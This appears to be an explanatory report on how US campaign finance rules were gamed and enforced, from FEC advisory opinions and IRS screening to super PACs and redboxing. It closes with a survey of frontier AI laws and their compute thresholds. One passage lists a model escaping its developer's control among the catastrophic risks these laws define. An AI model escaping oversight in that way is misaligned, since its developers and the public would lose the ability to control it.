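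Groups that asked the FEC for an opinion did not always get an answer. In February 2012 Free Speech, a Wyoming group with three members, asked about 11 ads on which it meant to spend $10,000. An opinion needs the votes of four of the six commissioners, and in April they split 3–3 on two rival drafts, according to the FEC's *Certification* (2012). The table shows what the group eventually learned, according to the FEC's *AO 2012-11* (2012). It also shows the answers to a similar request from the National Defense Committee, as summarized in the FEC's *AO 2012-27 Some of Group's Communications Ruled Not Express Advocacy or Solicitations*.

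| FEC's answer | Free Speech | National Defense Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Express advocacy | 2 ads | 0 ads |
| Not express advocacy | 4 ads | 3 ads |
| No answer | 5 ads | 4 ads |

The commissioners could not agree on half of the 18 ads. They agreed that two were express advocacy. Both told viewers to vote against people who took a certain position, so part (a) was enough to cover them. The four Free Speech ads they cleared did not refer to an election. The commissioners also could not say whether Free Speech would have to register as a political committee.

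Free Speech sued, complaining that it had received "three contradictory draft advisory opinions". It lost, and the Tenth Circuit (2013) upheld part (b), as the Fourth Circuit had.

A divided commission affects speakers differently depending on their legal advice. The FEC also needs four votes to open an investigation, so a sponsor with experienced lawyers could see that three commissioners read part (b) narrowly and run a borderline ad at fairly low risk. A small group with no lawyer was more likely to take the rule at face value. Hunter and colleagues concede that their resistance to a broad reading does not remove the threat of enforcement for future speakers.

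### The tax agency's test

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, used an even looser test, which it applied to whole organizations. "Social welfare" nonprofits, known as 501(c)(4)s after their section of the tax code, generally pay no income tax and do not have to name their donors publicly. A 1959 regulation requires them to engage "primarily" in promoting social welfare, which does not include campaigning for or against candidates. The IRS has not said how much campaigning is too much. To decide whether an activity counts as campaigning, it considers all the "facts and circumstances". In 2004 it published six factors that suggest an ad is political, such as running close to an election, and five that suggest it is not, such as naming a specific bill, but it did not say how much weight each factor has.

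After *Citizens United*, this uncertainty helped groups willing to take risks. Many lawyers advised that a nonprofit was safe if it spent less than half its money on campaigns. Crossroads GPS, a Republican-aligned group, told the IRS in its 2010 application that its election spending would be limited. It then reported more than $70 million in election spending to the FEC for the 2012 elections. Under the lawyers' rule of thumb, a group could run more campaign ads if it also bought more issue ads, even if those criticized the same candidates.

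Smaller groups, by contrast, faced long delays. From 2010, IRS staff had to pick out applications that might involve too much politics, which they did partly by looking for names containing "Tea Party", "Patriots" or "9/12", all common among conservative activists. In May 2013 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported on 296 applications that staff had set aside. By December 2012 the IRS had approved 108 and rejected none, and applicants had withdrawn 28. The remaining 160 had been open for 206 to 1,138 days. Staff had also asked some groups for unnecessary information, including donors' names.

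IRS staff did not understand the standard well enough to apply it, so they made up a crude bright line and did not tell applicants about it. Many Republicans believed the IRS was deliberately obstructing President Obama's opponents. The Justice Department closed its investigation in 2015 without charges, saying it had found mismanagement but no evidence of political motives. In 2017 the inspector general reported that staff had also searched for terms such as "Progressive" and "Occupy", and the IRS apologized to some of the conservative groups in a court settlement. Bias is hard to prove or rule out under a test like this, because nobody can say how the IRS should have decided each application.

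In November 2013 the IRS proposed a sharper rule. It would have counted even nonpartisan voter registration drives as political, along with any public communication that named a candidate within 60 days of a general election. The agency received more than 150,000 comments, and both the ACLU and Tea Party groups objected. The IRS withdrew the proposal in 2014, and from the end of 2015 Congress used spending bills to stop it from issuing another.

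### Evidence that people stayed silent

The evidence of chilled speech in these disputes is mostly testimony and case histories. Researchers could count sham issue ads because television stations broadcast them, but they had no similar record of the ads people decided not to make.

The *Buckley* record was thin even on disclosure. Opponents of the law argued that donors feared publicity, and offered testimony from several minor-party officials that one or two people had refused to contribute. The U.S. Supreme Court found that this did not outweigh the public's interest in disclosure. But it recognized that this fear could be hard to prove, because a party might need witnesses who were too frightened to donate but willing to testify about it. The Court therefore required a party to show only a "reasonable probability" that disclosure would expose its donors to threats, harassment or reprisals.

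Among these cases, *Jennings* has the best evidence. The Times refused the ad in September, then printed a version containing the whole original in October, once the court had removed the threat of prosecution. Parker found no sign that the Times had acted in bad faith or that the parties had staged the dispute. But the case involves only one ad, and the newspaper was reacting to criminal penalties and a certificate system as well as to vague wording.

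Later claims of chill are weaker because they come mainly from groups that needed to show harm to sue. The Real Truth About Obama filed its complaint on July 30, 2008, six days after it formed, according to the FEC. Its fear may have been sincere, but it had no earlier advertising against which to measure a decline. The 28 withdrawn tax applications are also inconclusive, since a 501(c)(4) can operate without IRS approval and applicants may have had other reasons to withdraw.

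Spending on issue ads rose steeply between the 1996 and 2000 elections. Part (b) was in force throughout, so it did not deter the large sponsors, who had good reason to be confident because the FEC kept losing in court. But the national totals show very little about small groups, because a group like Free Speech could have given up a whole $10,000 campaign without noticeably changing them.

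## Did sharper lines and anti-circumvention rules stop the gaming?

In 2002 the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act created a new category of campaign ad, the electioneering communication, defined by where and when an ad runs and whom it names rather than by its wording. The Yellowtail ad would have fallen into this category whatever the sponsor told viewers to do. The Act also banned the national parties from raising soft money. The new rules worked in the narrow sense that advertisers could no longer avoid them by leaving out a few words, and the national parties lost their soft money. But a good part of the money moved to dates, media and organizations that the Act did not cover, and over the next 24 years the Supreme Court struck down many of the limits.

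### The new line

An ad has to meet all four conditions in the table, which follows the current regulation, the eCFR's *Electioneering communication*. (The eCFR is the government's online edition of its regulations.)

| Condition | What counts | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Broadcast, cable or satellite television and radio | Internet, print, mail, billboards, phone calls |
| Candidate | A federal candidate's name, nickname or picture, or a phrase such as "your Congressman" | An ad that discusses only an issue |
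| Timing | The 60 days before a general election, or the 30 days before a primary or party convention | The rest of the year |
| Audience | At least 50,000 people in the candidate's district or state can receive it | Smaller audiences |

The audience test is based on how many people could receive the ad, whether or not they watch it, so applying it doesn't require guessing at the sponsor's motives. For a local cable system, the sponsor multiplies the number of subscribers in the district by the average household size. At 2.5 people per household, 19,000 subscribers equal 47,500 people, and the ad is exempt. With 20,000 subscribers, the total is 50,000, and the ad is covered.

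The regulation also protects sponsors who check first. If the website of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, shows that an ad cannot reach 50,000 people in the district, the sponsor has a "complete defense". Where the FCC has no figure, the sponsor can rely on a letter from the station. The FEC (2002) expected the database to be difficult to build, but once it existed, a small group could look up the answer without asking for an advisory opinion.

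Inside the window, corporations and unions could not pay for such an ad with treasury money. Other sponsors could pay for one, but anyone who spent more than $10,000 in a calendar year making and airing these ads had to report to the FEC within 24 hours.

People can avoid a dollar trigger by splitting their payments. Suppose a sponsor buys $19,000 of airtime for the last week of a campaign, paying half in October and half in January. Neither year's payments exceed the $10,000 trigger, so the sponsor would never have to report. Congress therefore counted a signed contract to pay as a payment, so this sponsor passes the trigger on the day it signs. A lower court struck the clause down because it could force people to disclose ads that never ran. The Supreme Court restored it in *McConnell* (2003), pointing to the "significant loophole" that would otherwise open.

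Congress also wrote a second definition, to take effect if a final court ruling rejected the first. It covered any broadcast, cable or satellite ad that promoted, supported, attacked or opposed a candidate and was "suggestive of no plausible meaning other than an exhortation to vote" for or against that candidate. It had no time window or minimum audience size, so it would have replaced a bright-line rule with a standard.

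The fallback definition nearly came into use. The three-judge court that first heard the case rejected the main definition by two votes to one. It kept the fallback but deleted the "no plausible meaning" part, which left a test broader and vaguer than the one Congress had written. Business groups objected that this did not cure the vagueness. The Supreme Court then upheld the main definition, which made the fallback unnecessary.

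The FEC had also created gaps by exempting charities and ads that stations aired for free. After a court rejected these exemptions in *Shays v. FEC*, the FEC removed them, effective January 2006.

### What the courts left of it

The challengers in *McConnell* argued that the Constitution protected any ad without express advocacy. The Court disagreed, five to four, because it had required express advocacy in *Buckley* only to cure a statute's vagueness. The components of the new definition were "both easily understood and objectively determinable", so the definition did not need that requirement.

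The law's breadth was a harder question, because a precise line can still restrict the wrong people. The Court reasoned that Congress could restrict corporate ads in the window if they were the "functional equivalent" of express advocacy, and that most of them were. It assumed that the reasons for regulation might not apply to genuine issue ads, but held that the challengers had not shown that the law covered enough of those to strike down the whole provision.

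In July 2004 Wisconsin Right to Life, an anti-abortion nonprofit, began running plausible issue ads on the radio about the Senate filibuster of judicial nominees. In one, a bride's father puts off giving his daughter away by explaining how to install drywall. A narrator then says senators are delaying votes in the same way, and asks listeners to tell Senators Feingold and Kohl to oppose the filibuster. Because Feingold was running for reelection, starting on August 15, 30 days before the primary, the group could no longer pay for the ads from its treasury. It asked a court for permission to keep doing so, lost, and kept the ads off the air.

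This is better evidence of lost speech than most of the vagueness cases provide, because the ads were already running and the group stopped them because of a date in the statute. But the example is less innocent than it sounds, since the group's own PAC had campaigned against Feingold, as Justice Souter pointed out in dissent. The group could have paid for the ads through that PAC or left Feingold's name out.

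In the Supreme Court's *FEC v. Wisconsin Right to Life, Inc.* (2007), Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the ban could apply only to an ad with "no reasonable interpretation" except as a call to elect or defeat a particular candidate. He told courts to judge an ad by what it said, not by its sponsor's intentions or its likely effect, and to resolve any doubt in the speaker's favor. The filibuster ads clearly fell outside the ban because they took a position on a matter before the Senate and did not mention an election, a party or anyone's fitness for office.

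Justice Scalia agreed that the group should win but thought this test was as vague as the ones *Buckley* had rejected. Roberts reasonably replied that the test applied only to ads that already met the bright-line definition. A speaker who wanted certainty could still get it by running the ad earlier or not naming the candidate. The line and the test together protected more genuine issue ads than the line alone, but a sponsor could now run an ad inside the window by building it around a pending bill and asking viewers to phone the candidate. The Yellowtail ad would probably still have failed the test, because it attacked Yellowtail's character.

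Roberts's wording is very close to the fallback standard Congress wrote in 2002. Congress meant that standard to replace the line if necessary, but after 2007 the ban applied to a corporate ad only if it met both.

Three years later, the Court struck down the ban itself. Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit, had made a 90-minute film attacking Hillary Clinton and wanted to offer it free on cable during the 2008 primaries. The Court found that the film could only reasonably be interpreted as an appeal to vote against her. It then held, five to four, that the government could not ban corporations from paying for independent campaign speech of any kind. Eight justices voted to keep the disclosure rules.

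The 2002 definition therefore still triggers disclosure requirements. The FEC's *Making electioneering communications* explains that corporations and unions may now run these ads, but they must identify themselves in the ad and report to the agency once they spend more than $10,000 in a year.

### Where the money went

Some of the gaming moved to earlier dates. In 2004 the 60-day window opened on September 3. Swift Boat Veterans for Truth, a group that attacked John Kerry's war record, launched its first television ad on August 5, a week after his party's convention had ended. In 2012 two conservative nonprofits, Crossroads GPS and Americans for Prosperity, had spent almost $60 million on television ads about the presidential race by early August, according to the news organization ProPublica. Most of those ads ran outside the windows and avoided express advocacy, so the groups did not have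 to report them to the FEC.

The Swift Boat group was a "527", named after the section of the tax code that covers political organizations. These groups took unlimited donations and maintained that they were not political committees under election law, since they did not use express advocacy. Those active in federal elections raised about $400 million for 2004, up from about $150 million for 2002. The increase was about half of the roughly $500 million in soft money that the national parties had raised for the 2002 elections, the last before the ban. Half is probably a generous estimate of how much money got around the ban through 527s, since some of the increase might have come anyway in a close presidential race.

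The FEC acted against several 527s, but slowly. In December 2006, two years after the 2004 election, the Swift Boat group, which had spent more than $20 million, agreed to pay $299,500 for failing to register as a political committee.

The internet was a minor advertising medium when Congress left it out of the definition of electioneering communications. In the 2024 elections, political advertisers spent more than $1.3 billion on Google and Meta alone. Much of that came from candidates and political committees, which have to report their spending in any medium. Other spenders have to report express advocacy, including online. But an outside group can still run an online ad attacking a named candidate's record the day before the election without making an electioneering communication. Some states have addressed the same problem in their own laws. The Brennan Center's *State Electioneering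 Communication Definitions* counts 25 states with their own definitions, most of which extend beyond broadcasting.

Sponsors who wanted secrecy gained more from a change in the reporting rule than from switching to another medium. According to an archived federal guide, *Electioneering Communications*, sponsors had to name every donor who had given them $1,000 or more since the start of the previous year. In December 2007, while adapting its rules to the Wisconsin case, the FEC decided that a corporation or union had to name only people who gave "for the purpose of furthering" electioneering communications. Few donors state that purpose when they give. Chris Van Hollen, a congressman who sued over the change, calculated that sponsors disclosed the sources of less than 10 percent of the $79.9 million they spent on these ads for the 2010 elections. An appeals court upheld the FEC's rule in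 2016.

Voters may learn little about who is behind an ad even when the rules cover it. A group called Conservatives Network formed during Missouri's 2022 Republican Senate primary and spent over $600,000 on an electioneering ad supporting Eric Schmitt. It then went dormant, according to Campaign Legal Center's *CLC Alleges Dark Money Group Illegally Concealed Donors* (2026). Nearly four years later, the public still does not know who paid for the ad. The center, a nonprofit that favors stricter campaign finance law, argues that the group should have registered as a political committee.

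Since 2010 the largest sums have gone through super PACs. Two months after *Citizens United*, a federal appeals court held that the government could not limit donations to a committee that only spends independently. Such a committee can take any amount from a person, company or union and tell viewers to "vote for" whomever it likes. Super PACs spent about $60 million on independent campaigning in the 2010 elections, $600 million in 2012 and $2.7 billion in 2024, according to OpenSecrets, which tracks political money. They have to name their donors, but a donor can be a nonprofit that does not name its own. A wealthy sponsor therefore doesn't need to avoid the magic words unless it wants to stay anonymous.

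### One donor, many committees

The limits on gifts to candidates survived all this, and several anti-circumvention rules protect them. One rule stops donors from getting around the limits by setting up many PACs. A PAC may give a candidate $5,000 per election, so without the rule a union with 50 local branches could set up 50 PACs and give $250,000. In 1976 Congress made all committees established, financed, maintained or controlled by the same company, union or person share a single limit.

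The rule has held up fairly well for direct gifts, because the branches of a union or the subsidiaries of a company are easy to identify. It is less effective when the committees have no formal tie. The FEC then has to weigh signs such as overlapping officers or one group's power to hire the other's staff.

The rule can also go too far. Under the 2002 Act, once a party had chosen its nominee, it had to pick between large spending coordinated with the nominee and independent spending on express advocacy. The Act treated all of the party's national, state and local committees as one for this purpose. The Court noted in *McConnell* that if a single local committee ran one independent ad containing the magic words, the national party would be limited to $5,000 of coordinated spending on that candidate, when it might otherwise have spent up to $1.6 million in a Senate race. The Court struck the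 provision down.

Affiliation matters less for super PACs because they have no donation limit to get around by forming more committees, but they still have to disclose their ties. In a 2021 complaint to the FEC, Campaign Legal Center alleged that five established super PACs had set up and financed 18 others, which had not reported the affiliation. According to the center (2021), the rule gives a committee ten days to name its affiliates. The 18 had spent over $200 million on races between 2017 and 2020, according to Common Dreams' *Targeting Dark Money Attacking Democracy, Watchdog Files FEC Complaint* (2021).

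The 2002 Act uses the same "establish, finance, maintain or control" wording to stop federal officeholders from running soft-money groups. In September 2026, Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint alleging that President Trump had broken this rule. The complaint cites his own statements that he controls MAGA Inc., a super PAC that has raised over $400 million.

### Borrowed names and earmarks

A donor who has reached his limit can evade it by asking an employee or relative to write another check and then paying that person back. Federal law bans giving in the name of another, and violators face criminal prosecution and serious penalties. In 2023 Ryan Salame, an executive at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, pleaded guilty to taking part in a straw-donor scheme. Prosecutors said that he and his colleagues had made more than 300 political contributions through straw donors or with corporate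 funds. Investigators discovered the scheme only after FTX had collapsed and they had its records.

The ban is weaker against a company created only to donate. In 2011, W Spann LLC was formed in Delaware, gave $1 million to a super PAC supporting Mitt Romney and dissolved within a few months. A former colleague of Romney's then came forward as the source. The FEC's lawyers wanted to investigate, but the commissioners split 3–3 in 2016. The Republican members argued that donors had lacked fair notice of how the ban applied to such companies after *Citizens United*. Speakers had made the same objection to vague rules on ads, and here it protected a donor who had plainly tried to conceal their identity.

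Earmarking rules cover money that passes through a legitimate third party. If a donor gives to a party committee on the understanding that it will pass the money to a particular candidate, the law treats the gift as one to the candidate. For 2025 and 2026, an individual may give a candidate $3,500 per election and a national party committee $44,300 a year. A donor who sends the party $44,300 with instructions to pass it to one senator has therefore broken the law, but he probably has not if he sends the same check without instructions, even if everyone involved knows which senator he supports. In *Colorado II*, a 2001 case about party spending, the Supreme Court said the earmarking rule would catch only "the most clumsy attempts" to pass money through.

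### Coordination and the red box

Super PACs may spend without limit because they are independent of candidates, so their exemption depends on what counts as coordination. The challengers in *McConnell* wanted a bright line that treated spending as coordinated only if there was an agreement. The Court refused because a supporter who follows a candidate's wink or nod can be as useful to him as one who signs a contract. The statute therefore covers spending made in "cooperation, consultation, or concert" with a candidate or at his "request or suggestion".

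The FEC turned this broad language into a three-part test. Someone other than the candidate must pay for the ad. Its content must be of a listed kind, such as express advocacy or an electioneering communication. The sponsor and the campaign must have interacted in one of several listed ways, such as discussing the campaign's plans in detail or sharing a consultant who passes those plans on. An ad that meets all three parts is an in-kind contribution to the candidate, which a super PAC may not make.

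These lists have made coordination much easier to avoid. The last part generally does not apply when a sponsor gets its information from a public source, so campaigns post instructions for super PACs on their own websites, often inside a red box, which is called redboxing. The text typically says that voters in a certain area "need to see" a message. Consultants understand "see" as a request for television ads, "hear" as radio and "read" as mail. The page may also supply photographs, opposition research and details of the voters to target. Gabriel Foy-Sutherland, a political scientist, and Saurav Ghosh, a lawyer at Campaign Legal Center, found more than 200 federal candidates redboxing in the 2022 elections.

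A private phone call with the same content would make the ad an illegal contribution. The public-source exception has some merit, since without it a group could break the law by quoting a candidate's speech. But a notice written for one reader is a "request or suggestion" in any ordinary sense, and the statute does not require a request to be private.

Campaigns have used the content list in the same way. A group can plan an ad with a House candidate more than 90 days before the election if the ad avoids express advocacy, its functional equivalent and the candidate's own campaign material. In March 2024 the FEC advised that a group could coordinate door-to-door canvassing with a candidate, because canvassing is not a "public communication". The FEC's *Internet Communications* (2006) had already excluded most unpaid online material from that category. In the 2016 election Correct the Record,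 a super PAC supporting Hillary Clinton, relied on this exemption to work openly with her campaign. It spent about $9 million, much of it on staff, polling and other work that it said went into free online posts. The FEC dismissed a complaint, and in 2024, nearly eight years after Clinton's campaign ended, an appeals court held that the agency had applied the exemption too broadly.

### Donors named after the vote

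A super PAC has to report a large ad purchase within a day or two, but it names its ordinary donors only in periodic reports. The pre-election report covers money received up to the 20th day before the vote, so a group that raises its money after that day can advertise until the polls close and name its donors afterwards.

In 2017 a super PAC called Highway 31 used credit to achieve the same result. It spent more than $4 million supporting Doug Jones, the Democrat in a special Senate election in Alabama, and had not yet paid for the ads when it filed its last report before the vote. A month after Jones won, voters learned that two national Democratic super PACs were behind it. Congress had addressed deferred payments for electioneering communications by counting the contract as a payment, but it had no similar rule for a super PAC that owes money and expects a donor to cover the debt.

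Lead Left PAC did something similar in 2026. By mid-May, when it was less than three weeks old, it had reported spending over $2.4 million on Democratic primaries in Nebraska, Pennsylvania and Texas, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Pop-Up Super PAC Illegally Concealed Political Ad Spending, CLC Alleges* (2026). Its address was a virtual mailbox at a Staples store, the news outlet NOTUS reported, and online evidence suggested a link to the main Republican fundraising platform. Critics suspected Republicans of trying to help Democrats who would be easier to beat in November.

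Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* concedes that timing reports in this way is "not currently prohibited". The center's complaint instead alleges that Lead Left hid the firms it was paying behind two new companies, one of which the PAC's treasurer had incorporated.

### How the courts came to distrust anti-circumvention rules

In *McConnell* the Court had accepted Congress's "eminently reasonable prediction" that soft money would move from national parties to state parties and then to state candidates, and upheld rules to stop it at each stage. Near the end of the opinion, the justices wrote that money, "like water, will always find an outlet".

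By 2014 the Supreme Court had a different majority. *McCutcheon v. FEC* concerned a cap on the total one person could give to candidates, parties and PACs, which was $123,200 for the 2014 elections. The part that applied to candidates let a donor give the full $5,200 to nine of them but only $1,800 to a tenth. Chief Justice Roberts asked why the tenth candidate should be any easier to corrupt than the first nine. The government replied that the overall cap stopped a donor from sending large sums to one candidate through many committees. Roberts thought this unlikely because the affiliation and earmarking rules already restricted such schemes. He also objected to adding one precaution on top of another, since contribution limits were already a precaution against bribery.

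Justice Breyer disagreed. He described how a donor could write one check for $3.6 million to a joint fundraising committee, which would divide it among a party's committees and candidates. Much of the money could then be used to support a single candidate. Something close to the first step happened in 2016, when Clinton's campaign raised money jointly with the Democratic National Committee and 32 state parties. Politico found that May that less than 1 percent of the $61 million raised had stayed with the state parties. The transfers show that money can move easily through committees that are separate on paper. They were legal, and they do not show that anybody bought a favor, which is the only harm the Court now accepts as a reason for limits.

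The Supreme Court took the same approach to party spending in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission*, decided on June 30, 2026. For 2026, the limit on what a national party could spend in coordination with a Senate candidate ranged from $130,600 to $4,071,800, depending on the state. In *Colorado II* the Court had upheld such limits because a donor could otherwise use the party to get around the limit on contributions to the candidate.

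Justice Kavanaugh wrote the opinion for a 6–3 majority, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court opens floodgates to more coordinated campaign spending*. The FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) summarizes his argument, which began with *McCutcheon*. That decision had left the exchange of money for official acts as the only kind of corruption Congress could target. Kavanaugh concluded that the party limits were no longer needed to stop that exchange from happening through a party, because the limits on gifts to candidates, the earmarking rule and disclosure already protected against it. The Court therefore found the party limits "disproportionate", in a passage quoted in Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination*, and overruled *Colorado II*.

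The limits on what individuals may give to candidates and parties remain, as Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026) points out. The law firm expects spending power to shift towards the national parties. Parties disclose more than the groups that had been gaining on them, so the shift could make campaign money easier to trace. But preventing circumvention now depends largely on the earmarking rule, which the Court dismissed in 2001 as catching only clumsy attempts. In both *McCutcheon* and this case, the Court struck down one anti-circumvention rule partly because the government had others, which assumes that the others are enforced.

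### An agency without a quorum

On the day of that ruling, the FEC could not open an investigation or penalize anyone, because doing so takes four votes and it had had fewer than four commissioners since the spring of 2025. On December 7, 2026, it still had only two of its six commissioners, both Democrats, and a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters, according to *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). About a third of those matters were close to the five-year deadline for seeking civil penalties. Staff still published reports and flagged errors in them.

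The Senate was expected to vote that evening on two Republican nominees, whom a committee had advanced on party lines. Their confirmation would bring the FEC to four members, two from each party, and all four would have to agree before it could investigate anything. In *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, Issue One, which campaigns for political reform, welcomes the prospect of a working agency but adds that the rules it enforces are "full of holes". The group wants Congress to apply the television rules to digital ads and make advertisers name their donors before election day.

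One of the complaints waiting for the FEC concerns the AI industry's campaign spending. AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The largest network is Leading the Future, which opposes strict AI regulation. Its main donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network gave $10 million each to the super PACs Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes a Think Big ad that praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA".

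Campaign Legal Center (2026) filed a complaint against both super PACs in May 2026. By its figures, Think Big had paid $6.5 million, or 96.8 percent of its spending, to Lantern Production Consultants LLC, and American Mission had paid $4.1 million, or 94.4 percent, to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. Both companies were formed on October 30, 2025, used mail centers in Nevada as their addresses, and had no website. Campaign Legal Center found no other federal committee that had paid Summit Ridge, although American Mission reported buying services from it ranging from television ads to text messages.

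A committee that hires a consultant does not normally have to list the consultant's subcontractors. The center argues that this exception covers only genuine, independent vendors, and that these two companies were extensions of the super PACs. If so, the super PACs had to name the firms that did the work, and leaving them out was evasion. The evidence is circumstantial but fairly strong. The complaint does not allege that the super PACs hid their donors, whose names are in their public reports. The center guesses that vendors wanted to avoid being publicly linked to work against AI regulation, or to a network that supports both parties.

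The FEC has dismissed an allegation of this kind before, that President Trump's 2020 campaign routed payments through a few vendors. Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2022) challenged the dismissal and warned that others would copy the method. American Mission began buying campaign ads in December 2025, so the five-year deadline for penalties on its earliest payments falls at the end of 2030.

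## Which triggers does frontier AI law use today?

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI safety, so the binding rules come from the European Union, California, New York and Illinois. All four use training compute to determine which models they cover. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, and the states' is ten times higher, at 10^26. The states also use a revenue test to decide which developers have the heavier duties.

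### Where the numbers came from

The 10^26 figure comes from an executive order that President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. It required developers to tell the Commerce Department when they were training a model with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", and to report how they protected the model and its safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. No known model had reached 10^26 at the time, so the order gave the government warning of the next generation without covering existing general-purpose models. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

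By then state legislators had adopted the same number. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought smaller models could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold but has no cost test. Its definition of a frontier model, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces, contains the order's phrase about integer operations. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, contain the phrase too.

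The EU reached its threshold by bargaining. The European Commission first proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, and concentrated on risky uses such as screening job applicants. The European Parliament later wanted duties for the general-purpose models on which such applications are built. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted, preferring codes of conduct written by the companies themselves. In December the negotiators settled on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, then the best-known model, so the threshold covered the leading models of the day.

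Both thresholds were judgements about which generation of models to cover first, and neither is based on a finding that models become dangerous at that point. The models have since changed much more than the thresholds have.

### The laws already passed

| Law | Compute line | Size test for heavier duties | Capability element | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25, as a presumption | None | The underlying test is "high-impact capabilities" | In force, with duties for these models since August 2025 |
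| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | None | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 | Same as California | None | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Same as California | None | Takes effect January 1, 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |

In the EU, a developer whose model crosses the line has two weeks to notify the Commission. It must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Crossing the line only creates a presumption, so the developer may argue that its model doesn't belong in the category, and the Commission may add models that fall below the line.

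The states' compute threshold isn't flexible in this way, but crossing it triggers much lighter obligations. Under the New York law, a developer that releases a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a short report giving the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. The developer must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research.

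Most of the law's requirements apply to a large frontier developer, meaning one that passes the $500 million revenue test together with its affiliates. This developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model, and normally report to the state every three months on risks from models it uses internally. It must also file a statement of who owns it and pay a share of the regulator's costs.

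New York's main civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, also apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and publishes nothing has broken the law, but the attorney general cannot seek those penalties from it. The revenue threshold therefore matters more than the compute threshold to a company deciding whether to restructure.

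California's law has the same two levels. It gives developers 15 days to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Illinois adds an annual audit by an outside firm with no financial interest in the developer. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states have set a "de facto national compliance standard", since developers of frontier models will operate in all of them.

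None of the three states uses a model's capabilities to decide whether the law covers it. Capabilities matter later, in the definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Applying this standard takes judgement, and the developer makes the first judgement when it writes its framework. But the standard applies only to models above the bright line for training compute, so nobody has to apply it to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but took only 9 × 10^25 operations to train. The Illinois bill, as printed before final passage,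 encouraged but did not require developers to report incidents involving models below the line.

Guides to the New York law differ on whether the cost of compute matters because the test changed after the governor signed the first version in December 2025. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes that version, which classed a developer as large if it had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. It also had a $5 million cost test for some models with abilities similar to a larger model's. The governor signed an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment substituted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent. The amended definitions contain no cost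 test.

### The federal proposals

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It uses the states' compute threshold and their $500 million test, but it exempts any developer with revenue of $50 million or less in the previous calendar year, however large its models. Large frontier developers would need an assessment by a licensed outside organization every six months. The draft would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models.

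Obernolte's next bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), followed in July as H.R. 9925. It removed the $50 million exemption and divided developers into three tiers, partly by how much they spend on AI. The table takes its definitions from the bill and its duties from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

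| Tier | Who is in it | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model above 10^26 | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a framework, register, and undergo an annual audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization |

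These tests can classify the same company differently. Suppose a young company has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It earned $30 million last year. Over the past three years, it earned $60 million and spent $1.5 billion on AI development. In the three states it is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it must provide only the basic report and incident reports. The June draft would not cover it, while the July bill would make it a large frontier developer that must publish a framework and undergo an annual audit. If it offered the model in Europe, it would face the full set of systemic-risk duties, because the EU has no revenue test.

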